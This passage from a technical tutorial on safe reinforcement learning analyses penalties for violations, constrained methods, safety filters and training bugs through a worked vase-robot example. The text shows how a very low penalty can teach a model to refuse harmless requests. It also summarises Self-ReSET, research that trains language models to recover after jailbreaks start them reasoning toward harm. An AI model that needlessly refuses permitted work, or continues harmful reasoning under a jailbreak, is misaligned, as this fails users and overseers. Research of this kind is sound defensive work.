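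This rule leaves out the factor 1/C, which makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where C is 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty will grow anyway in a random environment, because each accident lowers the value estimates and so widens the gap between the lowest and highest estimates.

The penalty doesn't grow this way for the robot with the 1% shortcut. With c = 3 and no discounting, the penalty is again −3 − 10 = −13, so the shortcut is worth 6.93 − 0.13 = 6.8, compared with 1 for the long way. Accidents are too rare to lower the estimate at the start below −3, so the penalty stays at −13. Changing the robot's route would take a penalty of about −593, so it keeps taking the shortcut.

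The rule can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the robot enters a room where every way out breaks a vase. The value of being in the room is then the penalty, k. Once the estimate reaches k, the penalty falls to k − 10. The estimate follows and the penalty falls again, going through −13, −23, −33 and so on. The penalty stops falling only when the agent stops visiting the room, and the running minimum never rises again.

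Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the rule in their lava grid world. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. With a set probability, the agent slipped, and a random action replaced the one it had chosen. Averaged across 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, the learned penalty was larger when slips were more frequent, and the agent took longer, safer paths. The failure rate still rose with the slip probability because the agent started next to the lava. Slips were common enough to affect the value estimates, unlike the robot's accident, which had a 1% chance of happening.

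The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and compared it with three baselines over ten runs each:

- plain TRPO with the fixed reward of −1
- TRPO with a Lagrangian constraint on collisions
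- CPO, another constrained algorithm.

Both constrained algorithms used a cost limit of 0, the best setting found. All three baselines earned high returns but crashed often. Their episodes were short, which suggests that they rushed towards the goal despite the collisions. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return, because the reward favoured constant movement towards the goal. The results show that −1 was too small for this task, but not whether a larger fixed penalty would have worked as well as the learned one. In a second task, with one large obstacle in the way, random slips had little effect on failures or returns.

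The 2026 abstract also reports that agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control tasks. This supports using the rule to choose a starting value for k. The robot's problem with rare accidents remains, however, because the rule doesn't include an estimate of how rare they are.

The learned penalty also depends only on the range of task values, so it would be the same for a broken vase and an injured child. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that the method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, and they suggest weighting the penalty by severity. Choosing the weights would require much of the human judgement that the algorithm was meant to replace.

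### A limit on risk instead of a price

Designers often find it easier to choose a tolerable accident rate than a penalty. However, Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example in which no fixed penalty produces the chosen rate.

The agent starts in a safe state. It can stay there and earn nothing, or leave for a failure state and earn 1 point, which arrives one step later. With γ = 0.1, the point counts as 0.1. If the agent leaves with probability θ, its expected return and its discounted risk of failure are both 0.1θ. If the designers tolerate a discounted risk of 0.01, the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1.

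Now replace the limit with a penalty P, which arrives one step after the point. The agent maximises

0.1θ − 0.01Pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P).

If P is below 10, the agent always leaves, which carries ten times the tolerated risk. If P is above 10, it never leaves and gives up reward it could earn within the limit. At P = 10 the bracket is zero, so every θ from 0 to 1 is optimal. The desired policy is one of these, but it has the same objective value as always leaving.

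(This calculation treats leaving as a single choice. If the agent chooses again on every step that it stays, the permitted probability is about 0.091 instead of 0.1, but the tie at P = 10 remains.)

The example is consistent with strong duality, a standard result for such problems, which guarantees that at some penalty, at least one optimal policy also solves the problem with a risk limit. Several policies may be optimal at that penalty, though, and training might not find one that solves the problem with the limit.

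The robot has the same difficulty. Suppose the shortcut has a 5% risk of an accident, the long way has none, moves have a reward of 0, and the designers tolerate accidents on at most 1% of trips. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut on one trip in five. If an accident has a reward of 0, the average return of this policy is 0.2 × 8.55 + 0.8 × 7.29 = 7.54. If k is above −25.2, the robot always takes the shortcut and has accidents on 5% of trips, five times the limit. If k is below −25.2, it always takes the long way, for a return of 7.29. The one-in-five policy is optimal only when k is exactly −25.2, and then so is every other mixture of the two routes.

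Choosing at random between two routes is typical of problems with a risk limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a class of undiscounted problems, that an optimal permitted policy can choose at random between at most two deterministic policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. The limit applies to the average risk across trips, so the robot still takes a 5% risk on about one trip in five. Designers who find that unacceptable need to limit the risk on each trip.

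If the tolerated risk is zero, the designers can delete every action that could lead out of the safe set. This leaves an ordinary decision problem, which always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. This is why a large penalty works when the tolerance is zero but fails when it is 1%.

### What constrained methods offer

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit d on its expected total cost. If each accident has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the designers have directly set a maximum accident rate of 1%. The original transitions can stay in the data, so an accident doesn't have to end the episode.

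Lagrangian methods solve this problem by adjusting the penalty during training. They subtract λ points per accident, raising λ when the measured accident rate is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is below. For the robot, λ has the same effect as −k. While λ is under 25.2, the robot takes the shortcut, and its accident rate of 5% is 4 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 25.2, the robot takes the long way, its accident rate is 1 percentage point under the limit, and λ falls. If λ changes in proportion to these gaps, it rises four times as fast as it falls. The robot therefore uses the shortcut in about a fifth of training rounds, and its accident rate averages about 1%, which is the limit. But each version of the policy takes only one route, so an engineer who deploys only the last version gets an accident rate of 5% or 0%, depending on when training stopped.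 Keeping both versions and randomly choosing the shortcut version a fifth of the time would meet the limit.

The designers also have to measure the cost, which is slow when accidents are rare. An engineer needs about 300 trips in a row without an accident to be 95% confident that accidents happen on fewer than 1% of trips, and changing the policy makes the old measurements less useful. The limit usually applies to the finished policy, so the agent may exceed it many times while learning. The Safety Gym baselines had a limit of 0 and still crashed often. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say in their poster that earlier work usually allowed a much larger total cost, for example 25, so good published results are weak evidence about tasks where accidents should be as rare as possible.

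Several recent methods reduce these drawbacks. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, 2026) addresses the instability early in training, before the policy has learned where the limits are. Each update first solves a simpler problem whose solution moves towards the permitted set, then trains a neural network to copy that solution. Its simplest version matched or outperformed heavily tuned constrained algorithms. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that have only a fixed dataset. It treats the problem as a game between the policy and the weight on the safety penalty, and proves that the result is close to optimal if the underlying learning algorithm is. Training on a fixed dataset causes no new accidents, but the dataset has to contain enough information about past ones.

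*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses accidents during learning. The agent starts with a cautious policy, for example from a simulator or old data. It explores where its model predicts good results, and falls back on the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction suggests danger. The paper proves that the agent satisfies the safety constraint throughout learning with high probability and converges to an optimal policy. The method requires a cautious policy that is actually safe, which may be hard to supply in tasks where accidents are poorly understood.

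### Limits on every run

An average limit and a limit on every run lead to different problems, but descriptions of terminal relabelling sometimes fail to distinguish the two. *MOPA* says an early-terminated decision process has the same optimal value function as its constrained counterpart. That can be true if the constraint applies to every run, but it isn't true for the robot's 1% average limit. At k = −25.2, the relabelled problem has an optimal value of 7.29 and the constrained problem 7.54. The difference of 0.25 is the size of the accident penalty multiplied by the tolerated risk.

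Increasing the penalty without bound can enforce a limit on every run. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses such limits when transferring reasoning ability between language models, gives a reward of −n whenever the average cost so far exceeds the budget. As n increases, the optimal value falls or stays the same. If it stays finite in the limit, the optimal policy has zero probability of ever exceeding the budget, because any positive probability would make the expected penalty grow without bound.

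If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, all of them are worth minus infinity in the limit and the objective no longer ranks them. *The Weakest Link* treats this as a test of whether the budget is feasible. Before raising the robot's penalty further, the designers can run the same test by checking whether any policy delivers the parcel without risk. The only route has a 1% risk, so no policy does, and the designers have to accept some accidents, make the route safer or leave the parcel undelivered.

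## Training on relabelled transitions: what goes wrong and how it shows

The conditions on k in the earlier sections assume that the agent solves the relabelled problem exactly. Real agents learn from a limited sample of steps, usually with a neural network, and they can break vases even when k is correct. The cause may be one wrong line in the training code, or it may be missing data, since an edited record contains nothing from after the flag and an agent that has learned to avoid flagged steps stops producing examples of them.

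### Two ways to get the flag wrong

For each stored step, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target y:

- y = k if the step is flagged
- y = r if the task itself ended there
- y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) in every other case, including a time-limit cut-off.

The last line uses the algorithm's own estimate of the next state's value. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, so its true discounted return is 100. The designers restart it every 50 steps, and the code marks each restart as terminal. If the agent can't tell how much time is left, one transition in 50 is trained on as if no reward followed it, and the value estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98) = 33.6. With restarts every 300 steps, it would settle at 75.2.

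This error can hide a terminal reward k that is too high. If each step gives a reward of −1 instead, the true value of continuing is −100 but the learned value is −33.6, so an agent with k = −50 avoids the flagged step. When an engineer corrects the time limit, the learned value falls to −100, and ending the episode at −50 becomes the best choice.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the error reduces performance. Simulated walking robots were trained in episodes of 300 steps and tested in episodes of up to a million. Agents that bootstrapped at the cut-off did far better than agents that treated it as terminal. Even with training episodes of 200 steps, a bootstrapping Hopper agent learned to hop for the full million steps, about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found that the correction significantly improved performance,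 especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often. It describes the treatment of time limits as often overlooked or left undocumented.

The error also makes old data misleading, because an agent runs out of time in different states as its behaviour changes. A large replay buffer, which stores past steps, therefore fills up with endings that no longer match what the agent does. In a small grid world, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that larger buffers badly slow learning. Once they bootstrapped at the cut-off, buffer size had almost no effect.

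If the time limit is part of the task, the episode really does end there, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. This changes which k is safe. With free moves, k = 0 protected the vase because the long way was worth 7.29. But if the robot is at the start with three moves left, it can't reach the goal by the four-move route, so continuing is worth 0 and breaking the vase at k = 0 is worth the same. Harm that arrives after the deadline also doesn't lower the agent's return. When the Hopper agent knew the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode to gain distance, in a pose that would have led to a fall. This kind of training is therefore unsuitable for a robot meant to keep running past the limit.

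The opposite mistake is to store a flagged step with d = 0, as if it were a cut-off. The target is then k + γ max Q(s′, a′). For the robot with c = 3 and k = −5, breaking the vase leads to a state worth 10, so the target is −5 + 9 = 4. This is higher than the long way's −0.84, so the robot prefers to break the vase. To prevent this, k would have to be below −9.84.

In practice, the network's value estimate for the state after the vase breaks is less predictable. If every episode stops when the vase breaks, no recorded transition starts from that state, so nothing trains the estimate. The network extrapolates it from other states, and further training doesn't correct it.

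Sun and colleagues' pseudo-code for their early-termination method has this gap. It adds the termination reward to the ordinary reward and ends the episode, but the stored record has no done flag and the target always includes the next state's value. Their actual program may handle this correctly, but anyone who copies the pseudo-code will apply the penalty without treating the transition as terminal in the target.

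Bootstrapping after a flag isn't always a mistake, and Pronovost and colleagues chose it deliberately for emergency stops. The error is to choose k for a terminal target and train with a bootstrapped one, or the reverse. To check which target the code uses, an engineer can quickly compute the targets for the flagged records in the buffer, change the network's weights, and compute them again. If the code implements terminal relabelling, every target equals k both times.

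### Penalties that shrink or spread

Programs that play Atari games commonly clip each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same learning settings work for many games. Clipping can make a penalty no larger than the cost of a move. With c = 3 and k = −5, the robot's move cost becomes −1, the goal becomes 1 and k becomes −1. Working backward from the goal, the values along the long way are 1, −0.1, −1.09 and, at the start, −1.98. Breaking the vase is worth −1, so the robot breaks it. Lowering k to −500 changes nothing, because the program clips that to −1 as well.

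The solution is to insert k after clipping and set it below the value of continuing, measured in clipped rewards. Here, any k below −1.98 works. Dividing all the rewards by a constant is harmless as long as k is divided by it too. Subtracting a running average shifts the rewards, which has the effects described earlier.

A very large penalty can cause trouble even if it reaches the network intact. A table stores a separate value for each state and action, but a network shares its weights among them, so training on a flagged step also changes the estimates for similar safe steps. Suppose the network can't fully distinguish the first move of the long way from the shortcut, and its estimate for the safe move is 95% the true value and 5% k. With k = −5, the estimate is 0.95 × (−0.84) − 0.25 = −1.05, which does no harm. With k = −1,000, it is −50.8. Standing still forever at −3 per step is worth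 −30, so the robot stands still, even though the long way is as safe and as good as before.

The 5% is invented, and the real share depends on the network and the data. Sun and colleagues did find that lower termination rewards made agents more conservative in three navigation tasks, with fewer violations but also lower task reward. They used −10 in their mazes and −1 everywhere else. The added caution could come from spreading, since in theory any sufficiently low termination reward gives the same policy in a deterministic task. It could also come from a change in the best policy, since at least two of the three tasks involve chance, where a lower k has that effect. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

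To tell whether the penalty has spread to safe states or the area is risky, an engineer can start test episodes in safe states near the flagged transitions and follow a policy known to be careful. If the measured returns are much higher than the learned values for the same policy, the penalty has spread. If the two agree, the area is risky and the agent is responding correctly to k.

### Forgetting

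Suppose the robot's replay buffer holds 100,000 steps, and 1% of them record a broken vase. A training batch of 256 steps contains two or three of these, enough to keep the estimate for the shortcut near k. The robot learns to take the long way. After another 100,000 steps, new steps have replaced all the old ones, and the buffer contains no broken vases.

Nothing now holds the estimate in place, so the value of the shortcut drifts as updates for other steps slightly change the shared weights. When it rises above −0.84, the robot breaks a vase, collects new examples and learns to avoid the shortcut again. A table of values wouldn't have this problem, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience can forget sooner, since they have no buffer.

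Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found this pattern even on toy problems, where agents periodically return to catastrophic states after a new policy makes them forget that those states exist. They add a fear model that learns to predict the probability F of an imminent catastrophe. The method uses this prediction to penalise the learning objective, for example by subtracting λF(s′) from the target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10 and a predicted probability of 0.8, the target would fall by 8 before any catastrophe occurred.

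In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, agents with a fear model solved environments that the same algorithm failed to solve without one, and they did better on several Atari games. They also tended to learn faster, which the researchers attribute to the extra guidance in the reward. This guidance isn't potential-based, so it can change the optimal policy. The researchers prove a limit on how much this change can reduce average return, and show that the method tolerates some errors by the fear model. The fear model can also lose its ability to predict old catastrophes unless they stay in its training data.

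Terminal relabelling allows the simpler precaution of keeping flagged records in a separate store and adding a few to every batch. Old records usually go stale because their targets depend on estimates that keep changing. The target of a relabelled record is always k, so an old record is as good as a new one unless the designers have changed k or the rule for flagging.

The precaution can bias the value estimate when accidents depend on chance. Suppose moves are free, the shortcut breaks the vase on 1% of trips, and k = −100. The shortcut's true value is 0.99 × 9 − 1 = 7.91. If the store keeps every accident but the buffer discards most of the harmless trips, half of the shortcut records in a batch might be accidents. The estimate would then be 4.5 − 50 = −45.5. To avoid this, the engineer has to keep harmless records of the same action in proportion or give the accidents less weight in training.

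### What early endings contribute

Sun and colleagues make the main case for ending episodes at a violation. They claim the early-terminated problem has the same optimal policy as the constrained one if the termination reward is low enough. Their proof covers only deterministic tasks of fixed length. The earlier result from the Bellman equation also covers random transitions when the flag is on the action.

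Their more distinctive claim is that an agent needs less data if it stops at the first violation, because it never has to learn what to do in forbidden states. If half of 1,000 states are forbidden, their formula gives a ratio of 1,000/501, which suggests that an algorithm could lose about half as much reward while learning. The ratio is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee this saving, because the lower bound behind the formula comes from a problem in which every policy is permitted and early endings would save nothing.

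Ending episodes early also restricts where the agent goes. In a maze with lava, a random agent without early endings wanders over the whole map, but one whose episodes end at the lava stays near its starting point and gets little experience of the route to the goal. Sun and colleagues use a recurrent network to summarise the last few steps and pass the summary to the policy and value networks, which they expect to help the agent generalise to places it has rarely seen. When every episode began in the same place, this performed much better than the same algorithm without the summary. If the designers can arrange random starting positions, these address the problem more directly.

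In the maze tests, the agent earned 30 points per step at the goal and lost 0.1 on other steps. The full method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. No other method, including two designed for constraints, succeeded in more than 4 runs on the easy maze or 2 on the hard one. The methods also differ in their learning algorithms, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to treating violations as terminal.

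A cleaner comparison used three simulated walkers that must not fall, although this is only a loose constraint. Without the usual bonus for staying alive, the same two algorithms learned to walk when a fall ended the episode and failed completely when it didn't.

Some benchmarks allow a budget of violations, such as 25 per episode. Sun and colleagues instead ended training episodes at the first violation, and in a car navigation task this gave fewer violations and more reward than tracking the remaining budget. Ending episodes early fails when the task requires some violations. If entering a strip around the starting point counts as a violation and the rules allow one crossing, an agent whose episodes end at the strip never learns what lies beyond it.

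### When almost every step is a violation

Ending an episode at the first violation assumes that the agent can do something useful before then. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, for which this wasn't true. Its constraints had over 60 separate terms, covering joint torques, speeds, foot impacts, posture and more, and an untrained robot always violates some of them.

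In simulation, ending all future reward at any violation produced a score of exactly 0. This is unsurprising, because if the agent violates a constraint on every step, every target is the same and no action looks better than any other. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because every target would then equal that penalty. This baseline imitated the method of Sun and colleagues but lacked their recurrent network, so the result is stronger evidence against ending all future reward in this setting than against their complete method.

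Chane-Sane and colleagues replace the hard ending with a probability of ending, δ, that grows with the violation:

δ = the largest, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(1, excess of constraint i / recent maximum excess).

Here pᵢ is the highest probability that constraint i can produce, and the recent maximum is a moving average of the worst excess in each batch. The training target becomes

y = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′)).

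Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton-metres. If the robot applies 3.5, the recent maximum excess is 2 and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625, and the robot keeps 93.75% of the reward from that step onward. A torque of 3.2 would reduce the reward less, so the training signal favours smaller violations. As the robot improves, the recent maximum excess falls, and the same excess reduces the reward more.

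When δ is positive, the simulated robot continues without a reset and the algorithm only scales down the later reward, so the data includes the steps after the violation. Someone implementing the method should multiply rewards by 1 − δ, as in the paper's algorithm, not by δ, as one sentence of the paper's text has it.

Collisions and foot impacts had pᵢ = 1. For the other constraints, pᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so they became stricter as the robot became more capable of meeting them. A version with pᵢ = 1 for every constraint kept δ in proportion to the excess but also scored 0, which suggests that the low ceiling matters as much as the proportionality.

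| Method, flat ground in simulation | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| pᵢ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, an existing constrained method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The real robot then used the trained policies to attempt stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that expressed the walking task itself as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. The more cautious version often refused to climb stairs sideways.

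The method needs rewards that are zero or positive. For the vase robot at c = 3, scaling a future return of −0.84 by 0.9375 raises it to −0.79, so the agent would gain from a violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest adding a constant to the rewards, but if episodes can end, this also makes survival more attractive. A soft ending also accepts some violations while the agent learns, which is fine for torque in a simulator but a poor choice for a real vase.

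### Endings caused by earlier mistakes

A passenger in a self-driving car may put up with several uncomfortable manoeuvres and then stop the car during a perfectly good one. Terminal relabelling would flag the good manoeuvre. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a hidden cost that accumulates until somebody ends the episode. If C is the total so far and b is a measure of patience, the probability of an ending at each step is

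1/(1 + e^(b − C)).

With b = 5 and a cost of 1 per mistake, the chance that a flawless step ends the episode is 0.7% before any mistakes, 12% after three, 50% after five and 88% after seven.

The agent sees only the endings, but it can estimate the costs from them, because each step without an ending is also evidence. If episodes with many lane changes end sooner than others, lane changes probably carry a cost. The practical method, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the cost of each step from recent stretches of driving, labelled by whether they finished in a termination. It uses the lowest of the three estimates, so the agent doesn't avoid actions merely because it knows little about them. It then adds the estimated running total to the state and uses the probability of surviving the current step as the discount factor:

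Q(s, a, C) = r + (1 − probability of ending) × E[ Q(s′, a′, C + new cost) ].

This resembles the target in CaT, except that the agent has to learn the probability.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game in which the agent earned reward for overtaking, while collecting coins secretly annoyed the passenger. TermPG scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for an ordinary algorithm and 5.9 for the same algorithm with a fixed penalty on termination. Giving the ordinary algorithm a memory of past steps, without estimating costs, lowered its score to 3.4. In a second version, a model trained on 512 terminations by five people decided when to stop the car. TermPG scored 8.3 in that version, and the algorithm with the fixed penalty scored 7.4.

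Adding a fixed penalty to TermPG itself had mixed effects. It raised the score from 9.7 to 11.8 in a small version of Space Invaders and lowered it from 8.2 to 5.1 in Breakout. All these scores are task reward, which the agent has more chances to earn in longer episodes, so a higher score suggests fewer or later terminations but doesn't measure them directly. The model also relies on the assumption that mistakes simply add up. Training took 67% longer on average.

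Designers can check for this problem before adopting the method by training one classifier to predict flags from the current step alone and another to predict them from the last thirty steps. If the second is clearly better, the flags depend on history, and editing the record of a single step is the wrong approach.

### Learning to recover

A policy that is optimal in the relabelled problem doesn't need to handle the states after a flag, because it never enters them. A deployed agent may still enter them. For example, if someone bumps into the robot and a vase falls, the robot is in a state from which it has never taken a step. It might stop or drive over the pieces, and the edited records contain no evidence about which is better.

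Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, address this for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A disguised request, known as a jailbreak, can lead such a model to start planning a harmful answer, and once it has started it often finishes. Their method makes the flag the beginning of a training episode:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer to a prompt.
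2. A separate guard model labels the reasoning token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). If two tokens in a row look unsafe, the program cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores everything before the cut along with that token.
3. Later, the program gives the model the same prompt and the stored text, and the model has to continue from there.
4. The model earns 1 if its final answer to a harmful request is safe, or if it answers a harmless request safely without refusing. Otherwise it earns 0.

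The store holds only the latest 256 items, so the stored failures stay close to the ones the current model makes.

The researchers tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for one of them, Qwen3-8B. DAPO is the same reinforcement learning algorithm without stored failures. RECAP, which the researchers had to reimplement, trains on a fixed set of unsafe openings prepared in advance.

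| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Fortress, security-related attacks | 48.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| Continuing from 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

The last row measures recovery most directly and shows the largest gap, but recovery depends on the model. The weakest of the three recovered in 75% of cases after 50 unsafe tokens but only 40% after a complete unsafe chain of reasoning. Scores on mathematics stayed about the same. On one set of openly harmful requests, plain DAPO did slightly better than the method with that weakest model.

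In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94% of the guard's flags were correct, but it missed 904 of the unsafe pieces, about a third, and raised 104 false alarms. These figures imply that only about 340 pieces were safe, so the guard flagged roughly 30% of the safe ones. If only a tenth of the reasoning were unsafe, the same error rates would make about four flags in five wrong. A false alarm does little harm in Self-ReSET, because the model just practises continuing from a harmless passage, but in a scheme that ends the episode with a penalty, it would punish harmless reasoning.

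### Ending, penalising or discarding an answer

Zhang and colleagues don't compare their method with ending, penalising or discarding flagged answers, so their results can't show which of those works best. Their training formula does show how the three would differ. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

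Suppose 12 answers are safe and earn 1, and 4 are flagged. If the flagged answers earn 0, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. If they earn −5, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Lowering k to −500 therefore has no effect either, which is the same kind of problem as with clipping.

The size of k starts to matter when there are three possible rewards. Suppose that, for a harmless question, 8 answers are helpful and get a reward of 1, 4 are needless refusals and get 0, and 4 are flagged and get k. With k = 0, a refusal has an advantage of −1. With k = −10, the flagged answers lower the average reward to −2, which raises the refusal's advantage to +0.43, so the model learns to refuse harmless questions. In this group, a refusal has a positive advantage for any k below −2.

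Discarding the 4 flagged answers in the first example leaves 12 identical rewards, so every advantage is zero. The algorithm skips the prompt, and the model learns nothing from its unsafe answers.

Ending an answer at the flag creates a different problem, which is that training no longer rewards the model for correcting itself. If the program judges only the final response, an answer that drifts towards harm and then corrects itself earns 1. If the program cuts that answer off at the flag, it gets the same reward as one that would have gone on to give full instructions. Whether this matters more than the harm of letting the text continue depends on how the text is used. The program can safely let a private draft continue, but not an agent's command to delete a file.

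### Symptoms and checks

Several of these faults look alike in a plot of total reward, so the checks below use the stored records, the learned values or a few extra test episodes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent performs well up to the training time limit and fails soon after, or its learned values are too close to zero | The code marks time-limit cut-offs as terminal | Count the records with d = 1 at the time limit; there should be none unless the limit is part of the task |
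| The agent keeps making flagged transitions although k is below the value of continuing | The code bootstraps after the flag | Compute the targets of flagged records; each should equal k whatever the network's weights |
| Changing k from −5 to −500 has no effect on an agent that still makes flagged transitions | Clipping or standardisation removes the size of k | Print the reward or advantage at the line where the loss uses it |
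| The agent avoids safe states near the flag or stands still | The penalty has spread through the network, or the area really is risky | Compare learned values with measured returns of the same policy from those states |
| The model refuses harmless requests more often as k falls | A low group average gives refusals a positive advantage | Compute the advantages of refusals separately |
| Flagged transitions disappear and later return in bursts | Examples have left the replay buffer | Plot the number of flagged records in the buffer, and the learned value of a fixed set of flagged actions |
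| Episodes stay very short and reward never rises | The agent violates something on almost every step | Measure how many steps an untrained agent takes before its first flag |
| The same step ends some episodes and not others | The flag depends on earlier steps, or on chance | Predict flags with and without the preceding steps |
| One small slip in deployment leads to a much larger failure | No training data from after the flag | Start simulated test episodes just past the flag |

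## Replacing a blocked action instead of ending the episode

A safety filter checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and replaces it if it is unsafe. The episode continues, but the environment returns only the outcome of the replacement, so the designers have to decide what to store for the proposed action.

### What to record after a block

Suppose the robot loses 3 points per move and proposes the shortcut, but the filter makes it take the first move of the long way instead. The environment returns a reward of −3 and a next state from which the rest of the trip is worth 2.4. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 47 methods, describes four ways to record this transition, all of which keep the true next state reached by the substitute action. The table adds terminal relabelling as a fifth. The penalty in the non-terminal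 records is 1 point.

| What the training code stores | Learned value of proposing the shortcut | What the trained robot proposes |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut, with k = −5 and an ending | −5 | long way |
| The shortcut, with the substitute's outcome | −0.84 | either |
| The shortcut, with the substitute's outcome minus a penalty | −1.84 | long way |
| The substitute, with its own outcome | never updated | depends on the initial estimate |
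| The substitute's own record and the penalised record | −1.84 | long way |

The terminal record has the same effect as when the robot actually broke the vase, so the earlier conditions on k still apply. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose, so it can also learn from the steps after the block, which it stores as ordinary records of the long way.

If the code stores the shortcut with the substitute's outcome, proposing the shortcut has a value of −3 + 0.9 × 2.4 = −0.84. Proposing the long way has the same value, so the robot gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

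Subtracting a penalty breaks the tie. In theory any positive penalty is enough, because the substitute is one of the robot's own unflagged actions and can't be worth more than the best of them. The designers therefore don't need to know the value of continuing, as they would to choose k. The penalty also doesn't need to be larger when accidents are rare. The filter checks the action before anything happens, so the robot can always avoid the penalty by proposing something else.

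Storing only the substitute action gives an accurate record of the long way but no information about the shortcut. If the algorithm keeps its values in a table that starts at zero, the shortcut's value stays at 0, which is higher than the long way's −0.84. The robot then proposes the shortcut on every trip, and the filter always blocks it. If moves carried no penalty, the long way would be worth 7.29 and the robot would propose it instead. A neural network has no fixed starting value for the shortcut, so its estimate depends on what it has learned about similar actions.

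Designers must subtract the penalty from the substitute's reward rather than overwrite it. If the code replaces the −3 with a penalty of −1, proposing the shortcut is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 1.16, and the robot proposes it every time. The replacement reward would have to be below −3 to discourage the robot. A reward of −1 would have been enough if the transition were terminal, because no future value would be added to it.

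### When the substitute is worse or better than the agent's own choice

The tie depends on which action the filter substitutes. If the filter makes the robot stand still for one move, the robot loses 3 points and is still at the start, so proposing the shortcut is worth −3 + 0.9 × (−0.84) = −3.76. The robot therefore learns to propose the long way even with no added penalty.

If the substitute is something the robot couldn't have done itself, the robot can learn to propose unsafe actions to trigger it. Suppose a person intervenes by carrying the robot to the last step before the goal, and the code records the usual −3 for that move. Proposing the shortcut is then worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, so the robot proposes it. Only a penalty above 6.84 would stop this. Recording the transition as terminal avoids the problem because the learner gets no credit for what happens after the rescue.

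### Whether the agent learns to expect the override

The learning rule also affects decisions before the robot reaches the filter. Suppose engineers trained the robot without a filter, so it learned that the shortcut is worth 6. They then install the filter and store only the substitute actions. Before each trip, the robot can refuse the job for 0 points or make one move to the start for −3.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sets the value of the start to the highest estimate among its actions. The shortcut's estimate is still 6, so accepting the job appears to be worth −3 + 0.9 × 6 = 2.4. The robot accepts, but the filter sends it the long way, and the true return is −3.76. Further trips don't correct the mistake, because no new record includes the shortcut.

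An algorithm such as Sarsa, which uses the value of the action executed next, would calculate −3 + 0.9 × (−0.84) = −3.76 if the code stores the substitute as that action, so the agent would refuse the job. Q-learning gives the same result if its maximum covers only the actions that the filter permits. Krasowski and colleagues describe this change for action masking, in which the agent can choose only from verified safe actions. Recording the shortcut with the substitute's outcome also fixes the error, because it lowers the old estimate of 6 to −0.84.

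### How the records compare in practice

Krasowski and colleagues tested their four ways of recording a replaced action on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place despite disturbances. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each and two kinds of filter. One filter replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, and the other, called projection, replaced it with the closest safe action.

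With both filters, recording the proposed action with the substitute's outcome, minus a penalty, gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. It also outperformed the average of the same algorithms without a filter. Without the penalty, projection did much worse than random replacement. This fits the robot example, because random substitutes are often poor, which gives the agent a reason to avoid being overridden.

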